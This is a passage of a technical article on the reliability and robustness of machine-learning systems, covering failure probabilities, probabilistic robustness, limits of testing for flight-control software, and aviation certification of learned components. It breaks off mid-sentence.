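# Robustness and Reliability of Machine Learning Systems: Failure Probabilities, Guarantees and Tests

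## What reliability and robustness mean for a learned system

In engineering, reliability is a system's ability to do what its users require, for a stated time and under stated conditions, without failing. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adopts a similar definition from an international standard in its guidance on managing the risks of AI. A learned system, such as an image classifier, a language model or the perception software of a driverless car, gets its behaviour mainly from training on data, whereas ordinary software follows rules that a programmer wrote. Researchers who study learned systems often speak of robustness instead of reliability. *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (2026) defines robustness as a trained model's capacity to keep predicting reliably when its input data change in specified ways.

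The terms "reliability" and "robustness" come from different communities and lead to different measurements. A reliability engineer counts failures in use and divides by the amount of use. A robustness researcher typically takes one input, alters it slightly and checks whether the model's output changes. A system can do well on one measurement and badly on the other.

### Failures and how often they happen

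A failure is an output or action that breaks the stated requirement, whatever its cause. Littlewood and Strigini (2000), in *Software Reliability and Dependability*, argue for defining failure by a system's effect on its user rather than by whether a program matches its written specification. If they lost the article they were typing, they would not care whether the word processor had a bug, another application interfered with it, or the manual left out the side effect of a command.

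The simplest requirement for an image classifier is that it give the correct label, known as the ground truth, so every misclassification counts as a failure. Requirements can also treat some errors as more serious than others. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, give the example of traffic lights, where reading red as green is a safety problem but reading green as red only hurts performance. A wrong label on one camera frame is also not necessarily a failure of the car, which may have other sensors, a fallback or an attentive driver.

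Software failures are described with probabilities because nobody knows which inputs will arrive next, or which of the untried inputs would produce a failure. (Developers who knew which inputs would fail could fix the fault.) Littlewood and Strigini report that newcomers to the subject often wonder why anyone would describe software this way, since the program itself need not behave randomly. If it fails once on a given input, in a given internal state, it will fail on it every time until somebody removes the fault. Most trained classifiers are deterministic in the same sense.

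How often they turn up depends on what arrives. The operational profile is the probability distribution of the inputs and conditions a system meets in use, a notion that software engineers have worked with since at least the early 1990s. Write $Op(x)$ for the probability density that the next input is $x$. The overall failure probability is then

$$\lambda = \int_{\mathcal{X}} I\{x \text{ causes a failure}\}\; Op(x)\, dx .$$

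Here $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of all possible inputs, and the indicator $I$ equals 1 when the statement in the braces is true and 0 otherwise. The integral is the total probability of the inputs on which the system fails. Zhao and colleagues write it for misclassifications, but it works for any failure a tester can recognise.

Suppose a classifier gets 0.02% of daytime images and 0.8% of night images wrong. If 90% of a user's images are taken in daytime, $\lambda$ is 0.9 × 0.02% + 0.1 × 0.8%, or about 0.1%. If only half are taken in daytime, $\lambda$ is about 0.41%. The model is the same in both cases, so its failure probability is meaningful only for a stated profile.

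With one input per request, $\lambda$ is the probability of failure on demand, the chance that the system fails on a request from the operational profile. This measure suits equipment that waits for a signal, such as the emergency shutdown system of a nuclear plant. For equipment that runs continuously, engineers prefer a failure rate, the expected number of failures per unit of exposure, where exposure is the amount of use in hours, miles or tasks. Littlewood and Strigini cite a requirement of $10^{-4}$ per demand for some nuclear protection systems. The usual target for catastrophic failures of airliner flight control is $10^{-9}$ per hour.

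To compare a failure probability per demand with a failure rate per hour, you need to know how many demands occur in an hour. A classifier that fails on 0.1% of images and handles ten images a second makes 36 errors an hour on average. These errors may well occur in clusters, because a road sign that the model misclassifies in one frame is likely to look much the same in the next.

### Four ways to ask about robustness

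Robustness research begins with a single input. Treat a photograph as a long list of pixel values and fix a radius $\gamma$. The allowed changes are all the altered photographs within distance $\gamma$ of the original, a set that mathematicians call a norm ball. One common rule is that no pixel value may move by more than $\gamma$. An adversarial example is a slightly changed input that the model gets wrong although it got the original right, and often a person cannot see the difference. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, sorts the ways of measuring robustness into four questions about the ball:

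- Does a failing change exist anywhere inside it? The answer is yes or no, and a solver for logical constraints can sometimes settle it.
- How far away is the nearest failing change? The answer is a distance, the largest radius within which nothing fails.
- Which change does the most damage? Damage here means the loss, the number that training uses to score how wrong an output is, and attack programs search for the change that raises it most.
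- What share of the changes fail, if they arrive at random according to a stated distribution?

Extreme cases determine whether a failing change exists, how far the nearest one is from the original input, and how much damage the worst one can do. One bad photograph among billions of harmless ones is enough to show that a failing change exists, but it barely affects the share of changes that fail. A model has worst-case robustness, also called adversarial robustness, at an input if no allowed change alters its output.

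Suppose that adding random noise to a photograph makes a model mislabel it once in a million draws. The model lacks worst-case robustness at that photograph, even though it labels 99.9999% of the noisy versions correctly. Whether worst-case robustness or the failure rate matters depends on where the changes come from. An attacker searches for a change that causes an error and may find one quickly, while a camera sensor that produced exactly this noise would cause an error about once in a million frames.

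Zhao concludes that worst-case measures are suited to security, and that the share is more practical in benign surroundings, where a risk below some threshold is acceptable. That seems right, but it depends heavily on nobody trying to make the system fail and on the noise in the test resembling the noise in the world.

The share has a formula. Let $f(x)$ be the model's output for input $x$, and let $Pr(\cdot \mid x)$ be the perturbation distribution, the stated rule by which a tester changes $x$ at random. Probabilistic robustness at $x$ is

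$$PR(x,\gamma) = \mathbb{E}_{\,x' \sim Pr(\cdot \mid x),\ \|x-x'\| \le \gamma}\big[\, I\{f(x') = f(x)\} \,\big].$$

$PR$ is the average score over changed inputs $x'$ drawn from inside the ball, where an input scores 1 if the output stays the same and 0 if it differs. A value of 1 means that the output practically never changes, and the share of failing changes is $1 - PR$. One sentence in Zhao's guide gets this backwards by describing the formula as the probability of detecting adversarial examples. A tester can estimate $PR$ by drawing many changed inputs and counting how many leave the output the same, although rare failures require more sophisticated sampling.

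All of this concerns one photograph. To cover a whole population of inputs with distribution $D$, take the average of the local values:

$$\mathbb{E}_{X \sim D}\big[\, PR(X,\gamma) \,\big] = \mathbb{E}_{X \sim D}\Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{X' \sim Pr(\cdot \mid X)}\big[\, I\{f(X') = f(X)\} \,\big] \Big].$$

The literature calls this average total statistical robustness. It does not show how failures are distributed across inputs. A value of 0.99 fits a model that changes its output for one perturbation in a hundred on every photograph, but it also fits a model that is stable on 99 photographs in a hundred and changes its output under every perturbation of the remaining one. The difference would matter to a user who often takes the kind of photograph on which the second model fails.

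### The model that always answers "dog"

The population average of probabilistic robustness, as the formula stands, does not measure reliability, although Zhao notes that some authors call it "reliability". If a classifier returns "dog" for every image, no change to an input, however large, alters its output. Its probabilistic robustness is therefore exactly 1 at every photograph, and the population average is also 1. Yet if only one image in ten in the operational profile shows a dog, the classifier's failure probability is 90%.

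Zhao and colleagues used this example in 2021 to argue that evidence of robustness supports a claim of reliability only when the model's output is compared with the ground truth. The corrected definition replaces $f(x)$, the model's own first answer, with the correct label $y$, and scores 1 only when $f(x') = y$. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the first benchmark for probabilistic robustness, uses this definition.

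The two versions agree when the model classifies the original input correctly, but differ when it doesn't. If a model labels a photograph of a cat as a dog under every perturbation, it scores 1 by Zhao's formula and 0 by the benchmark's. Two papers that both report a "probabilistic robustness of 0.98" may therefore not be giving comparable figures. It is clearer to use the term only for stability of the output, and to speak of failures when the output is compared with the ground truth.

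Even with the correct label in place, the population average equals $1 - \lambda$ only if the photographs with added noise match the operational profile. Adding noise makes the population noisier than the one the tester began with. If the originals came from the camera in service, they already contain its ordinary noise, and the test adds more. The change must also be small enough to keep the correct label the same, since a perturbation that really turned a 3 into an 8 would make the old label wrong.

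A system can also be reliable without being robust. For every photograph, some small change may make the system fail, but such changes may be so improbable under the operational profile that users almost never encounter one. Finding adversarial examples therefore does not by itself give a failure probability.

These properties can improve together, but improving one can also worsen another. Zhang and colleagues compared 229 trained models on seven image datasets. Adversarial training, which trains a model on the most damaging altered examples that an attack program can find, mostly improved both worst-case and probabilistic robustness but lowered accuracy on unaltered images. Methods aimed directly at probabilistic robustness preserved more of that accuracy but improved robustness to attacks less. A developer who uses adversarial training to make a model more robust may therefore cause more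 failures on ordinary inputs. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much of the operational profile consists of ordinary inputs.

### Why authors mean different things by the same words

Reliability and robustness can also be related through the causes of failure. In *A Guide to Failure in Machine Learning*, Heim, Wright and Shriver (2025) attribute each failure to a lack of either reliability or robustness. They argue that separating the causes makes it possible to define formally why models fail and to connect the definitions to engineering concepts and real deployments. Their guide is for practitioners, and a division by cause helps someone who has to repair a model. It differs from the older engineering usage, in which reliability covers every failure that the user experiences. Littlewood and Strigini classify failures by consequence because users bear the consequences. The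 two views are compatible, but a count of failures "due to lack of reliability" in the sense of Heim and colleagues would leave out some of the failures that belong in $\lambda$.

Other authors treat robustness as part of reliability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), which draws on the practice of safety-critical industries, makes robustness one of four dimensions of reliability, along with others such as predictable ways of failing and limits on harm. Robustness there means acceptable performance when inputs or operating conditions depart from the nominal ones, which is far broader than stability under small changes to an image.

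*Why Improving AI Reliability Metrics May Not Lead to Reliability*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, treats resistance to adversarial inputs as one of five measures of reliability. The other four are performance on data like the training data, performance on slightly different data, the ability to recognise data that are very different, and how well the model's stated confidence matches how often it is correct.

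The Stanford team behind that work also tested whether the measures improve together, using more than 500 models and three tasks: recognising animal species, cancer in medical images and land use in satellite pictures. Almost every change to training improved one measure and left the others unchanged. The main exception was starting from a model already trained on a loosely related task, which broadly improved the measures but slightly reduced performance on familiar data. The choice of definition therefore matters, because a developer can improve reliability under one definition without improving it under another. The failure probability in use, which none of the five measures captures directly, may not change at all.

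### What a test result can support

Nobody knows all the inputs on which a real system fails, so testers cannot evaluate the integral for $\lambda$ exactly and have to infer it from a sample.

The simplest result is a clean run. Suppose a system passes $n$ independent tests on inputs from the operational profile without a failure. If its true failure probability were $p$, the chance of such a run would be $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which that chance has fallen to 5%:

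$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

where the last step uses $\ln(1-p) \approx -p$ for small $p$. Three thousand clean tests thus support a bound of 0.1%. With 99% confidence the 3 becomes about 4.6, which is where Littlewood and Strigini get their figure of 4,600 failure-free demands for a failure probability of $10^{-3}$. For $10^{-4}$ the number is 46,000.

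In the claim "a failure probability below 0.1%, with 95% confidence", the 95% is the confidence level of the statistical procedure, not the system's success rate. If testers repeated the procedure many times with fresh samples, at least 95% of the bounds they computed would be correct. From the same test results, a tester canclaim a lower bound on the failure probability with less confidence, or a higher bound with more confidence.

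Test accuracy, which developers of classifiers usually publish, can be treated the same way. A classifier that makes ten errors on 10,000 test images has an accuracy of 99.9%, and the best estimate of its failure probability is 0.1%. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which ten or fewer errors in 10,000 tests would have only a 5% chance. At that value the expected number of errors is about 17, so the bound is about 0.17%.

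This reading holds only if the test images come from the operational profile. Zhao and colleagues point out that they often don't, because developers tend to collect balanced data so that the model learns the rare classes too. If a tenth of the test images showed night scenes, the classifier of day and night images above would make about ten errors in 10,000. Its tester would report a bound of 0.17%, which is correct for that mixture, but the user who works half the time at night would see a failure rate of 0.41%, more than twice the bound. Testing on more images from the same source would tighten the bound but not bring it closer to this user's failure rate.

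Independence can also fail, because ten thousand consecutive frames from one drive hold much less information than ten thousand frames from different days and places. The system must stay the same too. Littlewood and Strigini describe how the UK nuclear industry treats a program as new after any change and requires its reliability to be demonstrated from scratch. By that standard, tests a model passed before retraining don't count as evidence for the retrained model.

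A bound of 0.17% is seventeen times the $10^{-4}$ per demand of the nuclear protection systems. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) made the comparison more generally: even on inputs just like those of their training, the celebrated image and speech recognisers of the time failed orders of magnitude more often than the critical systems that regulators usually certify. The National Academies' *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings*, about a report of 2025, likewise puts machine learning below the reliability that safety-critical uses demand. Those are judgements about a whole technology, however, and a particular system in a particular use can be better or worse. A claim about one system has to answer four questions:

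- Which failure does it count: a changed output, a wrong label, or harm to a user?
- Over which distribution of inputs and conditions does it hold, and how does anyone know that the system will meet that distribution in use?
- What evidence supports it: a mathematical proof, a number of independent tests, or a record of use?
- With what confidence does the evidence support the number, and under which assumptions?

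## Flight-control software: why testing alone cannot show very low failure rates

On a fly-by-wire airliner, computers read the pilot's controls and the aircraft's sensors many times a second and work out how to move the control surfaces. The target of $10^{-9}$ catastrophic failures per hour for such systems is less extreme than it sounds. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a system that meets the target still has about a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

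In 1993, Butler and Finelli, two researchers at NASA's Langley Research Center, argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that statistical testing cannot show that a program meets the target. Their argument is mostly arithmetic, and it applies both to a single program and to several programs that check one another.

### A million years on one test unit

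Butler and Finelli take as their example a failure probability of $10^{-9}$ for a ten-hour mission, which is ten times stricter than $10^{-9}$ per hour. They assume a constant hazard rate, meaning that a system which has run for a year without failing is exactly as likely to fail in the next hour as a new one. The mean time to failure is then

$$\mu = \frac{10}{-\ln(1-10^{-9})} \approx 10^{10}\ \text{hours}.$$

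A single test unit would run for about 1.14 million years, on average, before its first failure. Testing units in parallel divides this time by the number of units, so ten units would need about 114,000 years and 10,000 would need about 114. Fault-tolerant flight computers are so expensive that a test programme can rarely afford more than ten.

Even that wait would give weak evidence, because a failure rate is hard to estimate from one failure. To keep the risk of rejecting a system that meets the target to 5%, a tester has to accept any system whose first failure comes after about $5 \times 10^8$ hours, and a system ten times worse than the target would pass about 60% of the time. Waiting for more failures separates good systems from bad ones better, but it lengthens the test in proportion to the number of failures. By the 3/n rule, a run with no failures would have to last $3 \times 10^{10}$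 hours to support the target with 95% confidence.

The target looks just as remote when you count inputs instead of hours. Let $p$ be the probability of failure on one input, $K$ the number of inputs per hour and $t$ the length of the mission. If any wrong output counts as a system failure, then

$$P_{sys}(t) = 1-(1-p)^{Kt} \approx 1 - e^{-Ktp}.$$

At ten inputs a second, a ten-hour mission has 360,000 inputs. A mission failure probability of $10^{-9}$ therefore requires a failure probability per input of $p = 2.78 \times 10^{-15}$, or one failure in 360 trillion inputs.

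### Debugging runs into the same limit

When a program fails during testing, developers fix the fault and continue testing, and the program improves. A reliability growth model is a statistical model that uses the record of this process to estimate how reliable the program is after the latest fix. The method is appealing because developers don't have to test the final version from scratch.

Butler and Finelli tried the idea on data that Nagel and Skrivan had collected from six programs. Program A1 failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair, on 0.26% after the third and on 0.077% after the sixth. On a logarithmic scale the data lie roughly on a straight line:

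$$\ln p_n = 0.2358 - 1.415\,n ,$$

where $n$ is the number of bugs removed. Each repair thus cuts the failure probability to about a quarter of its previous value. If the line continued, the program would reach $2.78 \times 10^{-15}$ after 23 repairs.

The developers would have to find each of the 23 bugs before they could repair it. Just before the last repair, the program would fail on about one input in $10^{14}$. At a tenth of a second per input, the 23rd bug alone would take some 340,000 years to appear. For the other five programs, the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, although the number of repairs ranges from 9 to 58. The waiting times are similar because the last bug to be removed must have a failure rate not far above the target, however quickly the program improved before then.

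The extrapolation is also optimistic. It takes a line fitted to six points and extends it across eleven orders of magnitude, although the points were already flattening. Between the third and sixth repairs, A1's failure probability fell by a factor of 3.4, while the fitted line gives a factor of 70.

Littlewood and Strigini found the same flattening in test data from a military-style command and control system. After 40 failures and 6,380 units of running time, a growth model estimated the mean time to the next failure at 289 units. After 130 failures and 74,364 units, nearly twelve times as much running time, the estimate had risen to 1,054 units, less than four times the earlier figure.

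They explain this by how often each fault causes a failure. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early and developers remove them. The remaining faults rarely cause failures, so removing them barely helps. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, which in a safety-critical program could be worse than the old one. Most growth models either assume that repairs work or average out the setbacks. High confidence in a repair seems to require running the program for a long time afterwards, but the models were meant to avoid such long runs.

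### The exception: slow systems with fast tests

A testable target is possible if the system receives few inputs in service and a tester can run through them quickly. Let $R$ be the time needed to test one input. Since the first failure takes $1/p$ inputs on average, the expected test time is

$$D_t = \frac{R}{p} \approx \frac{R\,K\,t}{P_{sys}} .$$

Butler and Finelli hold $R$ at a tenth of a second and keep the target of $10^{-9}$ for ten hours:

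| Inputs in service | Expected time to the first failure in testing |
|---|---|
| 10 per second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 per minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 per hour | 31.7 years |
| 1 per day | 1.32 years |
| 1 per month | 16 days |

This exception doesn't help with flight control, because an aircraft needs ten or more inputs a second. Slow systems also tend to do more computing for each input, so $R$ usually grows as $K$ shrinks. A tester must also decide whether each answer is right, which often takes longer than producing it. The exception does suit an emergency shutdown system that waits years for a demand, and a target of $10^{-4}$ per demand is also far easier to test than $10^{-9}$ per hour.

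### What a clean record is worth

A system's record of never having failed may be stronger evidence of reliability than a count of failures suggests. Littlewood and Strigini examine this using Bayesian statistics, in which a probability is a degree of belief that is updated as evidence comes in.

Let $\lambda$ be the unknown failure rate per hour, and $T$ the time until the next failure. If the rate is $\lambda$, the chance of surviving $t_0$ hours is $e^{-\lambda t_0}$. To represent an observer with no prior knowledge, the authors give every possible rate the same weight. After $t_0$ failure-free hours, the observer's belief about the rate has the density

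$$p(\lambda \mid \text{no failure in } t_0) = t_0\,e^{-\lambda t_0},$$

where the factor $t_0$ makes the total probability 1. To find the chance of surviving another $t$ hours, average $e^{-\lambda t}$ over this belief:

$$P(T>t \mid \text{no failure in } t_0) = \int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda t}\; t_0\,e^{-\lambda t_0}\,d\lambda = \frac{t_0}{t_0+t} .$$

Setting $t = t_0$ gives one half, so a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failing. Its chance of failing on the next ten-hour flight is 10/1,010, or about 1%. To reduce that chance to $10^{-9}$, the observer would need $10^{10}$ failure-free hours, the same figure that Butler and Finelli reach by a different method.

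You could object to the starting point. Equal weight for every rate, up to absurdly high ones, describes nobody's real opinion of a carefully engineered program, and Littlewood and Strigini admit that it is unrealistic. They therefore repeat the calculation for a family of beliefs with two adjustable numbers, $a$ and $b$, for which the answer becomes

$$P(T>t \mid \text{no failure in } t_0) = \left(\frac{b+t_0}{b+t_0+t}\right)^{a} .$$

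The observer with no prior knowledge has $a=1$ and $b=0$. Suppose the program must have an even chance of lasting a million hours, and it has run for 1,000 hours without failing. An observer whose prior belief has, for example, $a = 0.11$ and $b = 837.2$ would conclude that the program meets this requirement. But that observer would have given the program a 45.8% chance of lasting a million hours before the test began. The test raised it only to 50%, so nearly all of the observer's confidence came from the prior belief.

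Under the formula, a test can matter more to an observer who thinks the program is either badly broken or extremely good. Suppose this observer gives the program an even chance of failing within the first hour. With $b = 0.001$ and $a = 0.1003$, the observer's probability that the program will run for a million hours without failure starts at one in eight and rises to one half after the same thousand-hour test. A thousand hours without failure are good evidence that a program isn't badly broken, but almost no evidence about which of the remaining possibilities is true, so the observer still needs a reason to believe that "extremely good" was likely before the test.

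That reason might be a development method with a good history. If a method has produced a sufficiently reliable product in all of $n$ past projects, and the observer again starts from ignorance, the expected chance of success next time is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. After ten successes in ten projects, this is 11/12, so there is a one-in-twelve chance that the next product misses its target. The calculation assumes that the new project resembles the old ones and that the old ones are known to have succeeded. For a target of $10^{-9}$ per hour, confirming those past successes would itself require an enormous amount of use.

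Some complex products accumulate such records. Littlewood and Strigini mention the US Bell telephone switches, which reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. But those statistics came from many copies already in operation, so they weren't available when someone had to decide whether to put the first copy into service.

### Three programs and a vote

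Hardware engineers reach very low failure rates by combining ordinary components. Three power supplies in separate boxes are unlikely to all break in the same hour. In the software equivalent, separate teams write versions of a program from the same specification, and the system takes a vote among their outputs.

If each of three versions fails with probability $p = 10^{-6}$ on an execution, and the failures are independent, the chance that at least two fail on the same execution is about $3p^2 = 3 \times 10^{-12}$. At one execution a second, this is $1.08 \times 10^{-8}$ per hour. Developers would only have to show by testing that each version's failure probability is as low as $10^{-6}$ per execution. But Butler and Finelli show that without independence, the same data are compatible with any system failure probability from 0 to about 1% per hour.

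Experiments suggest that versions of a program written by different teams do not fail independently. In the best-known experiment, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed on an average of 0.07% of inputs, but several versions failed on the same input much more often than they would if failures were independent. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level. One reason is that different teams may make the same mistake. Littlewood and Strigini give the less obvious reason that some inputs are harder to handle than others, which makes versions more likely to fail on the same inputs even when the teams work separately.

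Let $\theta(x)$ be the chance that a randomly chosen version fails on input $x$. The probability that two versions both fail on a random input $X$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\theta(X)^2\big] = \big(\mathbb{E}[\theta(X)]\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}\big(\theta(X)\big) .$$

If two versions failed independently, the probability that both fail on the same input would be the square of their average failure probability. The actual probability is higher by the variance in difficulty across inputs, which is zero only if every input is equally hard. If each version fails on 0.07% of all inputs, and all of these failures fall on the hardest 1%, each version fails on 7% of the hard inputs. Two versions then fail together on 0.0049% of all inputs, a hundred times as often as independence implies. This is a common-cause failure in which the shared condition is the difficulty of the problem.

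The experiments still found that voting systems were more reliable than single versions, though much less so than if the versions had failed independently. But nobody can measure this benefit at the very low failure rates that flight control requires. Suppose each version fails once in $10^5$ hours and the versions fail together once in $10^7$. A century of testing would probably pass without a joint failure, and a tester who concluded that the versions were independent would put the system's failure probability at $3 \times 10^{-10}$ per hour, over 300 times too low. Butler and Finelli conclude that experiments can never establish independence for extremely reliable programs, though they can refute it for unreliable ones.

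### If software is right or wrong, why not prove it right?

Butler and Finelli argue that software failures occur at random because a program's surroundings supply its inputs at random, and that failures occur more often in some surroundings than in others. Littlewood and Strigini remark that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another. Some engineers reject failure probabilities for software altogether, because a program does not wear out and its faults are there from the first day, so it either meets its specification or it doesn't. Butler and Finelli accept this reasoning, and even say that software reliability is meaningless in this sense, but they base failure probabilities on the inputs a program receives in use.

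If a program is either right or wrong, it might be possible to prove it right, and a sound proof covers every input without testing. Littlewood and Strigini thought in 1993 that proofs might eventually give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but that this was not yet possible for any problem. Researchers have since used proof-checking software to prove substantial programs correct, including the seL4 operating-system kernel in 2009.

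Machine checking has reduced the risk of errors in proofs. Littlewood and Strigini also pointed out that a proof covers only a formal description of the product and its environment, and this difficulty is harder to remove. If the specification leaves out a situation that occurs in flight, the program can be provably correct and still fail. Bridge engineers allow for such gaps by making the structure stronger than their model requires. Software has no obvious equivalent, because its failures come from particular combinations of events rather than from too much of some identifiable stress.

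### What certification does instead

Aviation certifiers have long accepted that they can't measure software failure rates this low. DO-178A, a 1985 guideline for airborne software, set no numerical requirement for the probability of remaining errors because its drafters found no way of estimating it that they could trust to the level required. Littlewood and Strigini objected that the certifiers wanted a very low failure probability and, because nobody could demonstrate it, settled for an insufficient method.

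The current version, DO-178C, dates from 2011 and takes the same approach. It assigns software a level from A to E according to how severe the consequences of a failure would be. Level A is for software whose failure could be catastrophic. Developers must meet 71 objectives at Level A, compared with 26 at Level D and none at Level E. They trace each requirement to the code and each piece of code to a requirement, test against the requirements, and measure how much of the program's structure the tests exercise. At Level A, the tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. Meeting these objectives shows that the software was developed with care, but it does not produce a failure rate.

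IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems in industry, looks more quantitative. It has four safety integrity levels, each with a range of permitted dangerous failures:

| Level | Per demand, for functions used rarely | Per hour, for functions used often or continuously |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10^{-2}$ to $10^{-1}$ | $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ |
| 2 | $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-2}$ | $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ |
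| 3 | $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-3}$ | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ |
| 4 | $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-4}$ | $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-8}$ |

Engineers calculate these figures from random hardware failures. For software faults, the standard mainly recommends development techniques, which become more demanding at higher levels. A program built to level 4 has therefore gone through a strict development process, but this doesn't mean that anyone has observed a failure rate of $10^{-8}$ per hour.

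Engineers can also design the rest of the system so that no program has to be that reliable. Littlewood and Strigini cite guidelines for the UK nuclear industry under which a safety case may never assume a failure probability below $10^{-4}$ per demand for safety-critical software. Any further reduction in risk has to come from separate safety mechanisms. This seems the most defensible of the responses, because testers can check a claim of $10^{-4}$. It works less well for aircraft, because they cannot shut down in mid-air.

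### Learned components: examples in place of a specification

The process rules depend on requirements that people can write down. Nobody can list every array of pixels that shows a runway, so developers use a learned component, such as a neural network, to find the runway in camera images. The training examples stand in for the missing part of the specification. In a conference paper, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) notes that it may be difficult to describe a learned component's behaviour fully by breaking down requirements, as developers do for conventional systems. Performance also depends heavily on the data, both in training and in use.

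Some standard software checks are therefore much less useful for neural networks. Developers can trace the code that runs a network to requirements, but they can't do the same for each of its millions of learned parameters. Processing a single image may run nearly every line of that code, so a high coverage score is little evidence of what the network has learned. Retraining on different images produces a different component, even if the requirements and the code stay the same.

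EASA is still working out its approach to machine learning. Issue 02 of its concept paper on the subject, from March 2024, contains the most detailed guidance. In November 2025 the agency proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which it says respond to the EU's AI Act and should maintain the current level of safety. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025) describes the proposal as the first of two stages, with a three-month consultation. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA explains that the framework would apply to all aviation sectors. The agency proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper in June 2026 and took comments until August 12 (EASA, 2026). This issue extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, and to operations without a human present.

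Issue 02 keeps conventional software rules for the code that runs a model and adds what EASA calls learning assurance. Among other things, an applicant should:

- define the operating conditions for the component, with a range for each parameter, such as brightness or camera blur;
- set requirements for the data, including where they come from, how accurate the labels are and how well they represent those conditions;
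- keep the test data separate from the training data, with no shared data points in safety-related applications;
- test the model's stability under expected disturbances such as sensor noise, and its robustness in adverse conditions and against adversarial examples;
- confirm that the model does not go on learning in service.

EASA initially limits its guidance for unsupervised learning, in which the training data do not include correct answers, to components at one of the lowest levels of criticality. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) observes that EASA does not specify the tools and processes for meeting its objectives, although the agency commissioned research on them and reported it in the *MLEAP Final Report*.

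### Generalisation bounds and the return of the test set

One of EASA's objectives does ask for a number. Applicants should provide "quantifiable generalisation bounds" and then check them on the test data. The generalisation gap is the difference between a model's error on its training data, $E_{in}$, and its expected error in operation, $E_{out}$. A bound limits the gap with a stated confidence:

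$$P\big(\,|E_{out}-E_{in}| < \varepsilon\,\big) > 1-\delta .$$

The probability refers to the draw of the training data, so $1-\delta$ is a confidence level. A classic result in statistical learning theory, which EASA gives as an example, is

$$|E_{out}-E_{in}| < \sqrt{\frac{d_{vc}\,\log\!\big(2N/d_{vc}\big)+\log(1/\delta)}{N}} ,$$

where $N$ is the number of training examples. The VC-dimension, $d_{vc}$, measures how flexible a family of models is: roughly, the largest number of examples that it could fit whatever labels they carried. More data tighten the bound and more flexible models loosen it.

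For neural networks, the bound is usually too loose to be useful. Suppose $d_{vc}$ is one million, which is modest for a neural network, and the developer has ten million training images. The bound then guarantees only that the error in operation is within about 55 percentage points of the error in training. Bringing the gap below a tenth of a percentage point would take about 17 trillion images. EASA acknowledges that bounds for large models are often too loose unless the amount of training data is unreasonably large, but it does not rule out tighter bounds in the foreseeable future.

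In the meantime, EASA suggests bounds that do not depend on the model's complexity, which applicants can compute from a large separate test set. This is sound advice, but it still relies on counting errors in independent tests. By the 3/n rule, an applicant claiming fewer than $10^{-9}$ errors per image with 95% confidence would need to test the network on three billion correctly labelled images without error. At ten images a second, a network with that error rate would still make about one error every 28,000 hours. The rest of the system would have to make the aircraft safe, for instance with sensors that catch the network's errors, and EASA asks applicants to use the test results in the wider safety assessment.

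All of these bounds assume that the data come from the operational profile. Meeting that assumption requires knowing how often each condition occurs, but a list of permitted conditions gives only ranges, such as the range of brightness a camera may meet. EASA names getting reliable information about these distributions as one of the major difficulties in judging whether a data set is complete. One method it suggests is to divide the space of conditions into cells and count the data points in each. With ten parameters and ten ranges for each, there would be ten billion cells, so most would stay empty in any realistic data set. The agency expects extensive expert judgement to compensate for the missing data. Conditions can also shift after approval, so Issue 02 calls for methods that detect when the environment has drifted from the training data.

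## An image classifier under random noise: estimating rare failures

Few developers can test a network on three billion separately labelled images. Testing one photograph under random noise is much easier, because a computer can make as many noisy copies as needed, and if the noise is weak, each copy keeps the original's label. The tester also chooses the noise distribution, so the result refers to a known distribution, though the noise in service may follow a different one. Under these conditions, researchers have tested for failure probabilities far below one in a trillion.

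They estimate only the chance that a stated kind of noise makes the model mislabel one photograph that it labels correctly without noise. Probabilistic robustness at that photograph is one minus this chance.

### Why a probability instead of a yes or no

Formal verification checks whether any allowed input violates a stated property. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, object that finding such an input doesn't show how often the property fails, and that proving none exists can take far too much computation. Exact verification is NP-hard, so its running time is likely to grow very quickly with network size. The paper's example is a network that classifies objects in the path of a driverless car. The manufacturer must decide whether the car is safe to sell, but the network will probably have some failing inputs, and even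 one without any would probably be too large to verify.

Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, add that inputs at the same distance from a photograph are not equally likely. Where nobody is attacking the system, a failure on an input that practically never occurs may be acceptable. They also object to checking only a few hand-picked photographs, since there is no principled way to pick them. Requiring any two sufficiently close inputs to get the same label would avoid that choice, but they consider this too strong for most real networks. In fact, no useful classifier can satisfy it, only one that gives every image the same label, like the model that always answers "dog". If you gradually turn a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog, the label of any other classifier has to change somewhere, and the images just before and after the change are almost identical.

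Their own definition works with pairs of inputs drawn from the input distribution $D$. If $f$ gives the model's numerical scores, they require

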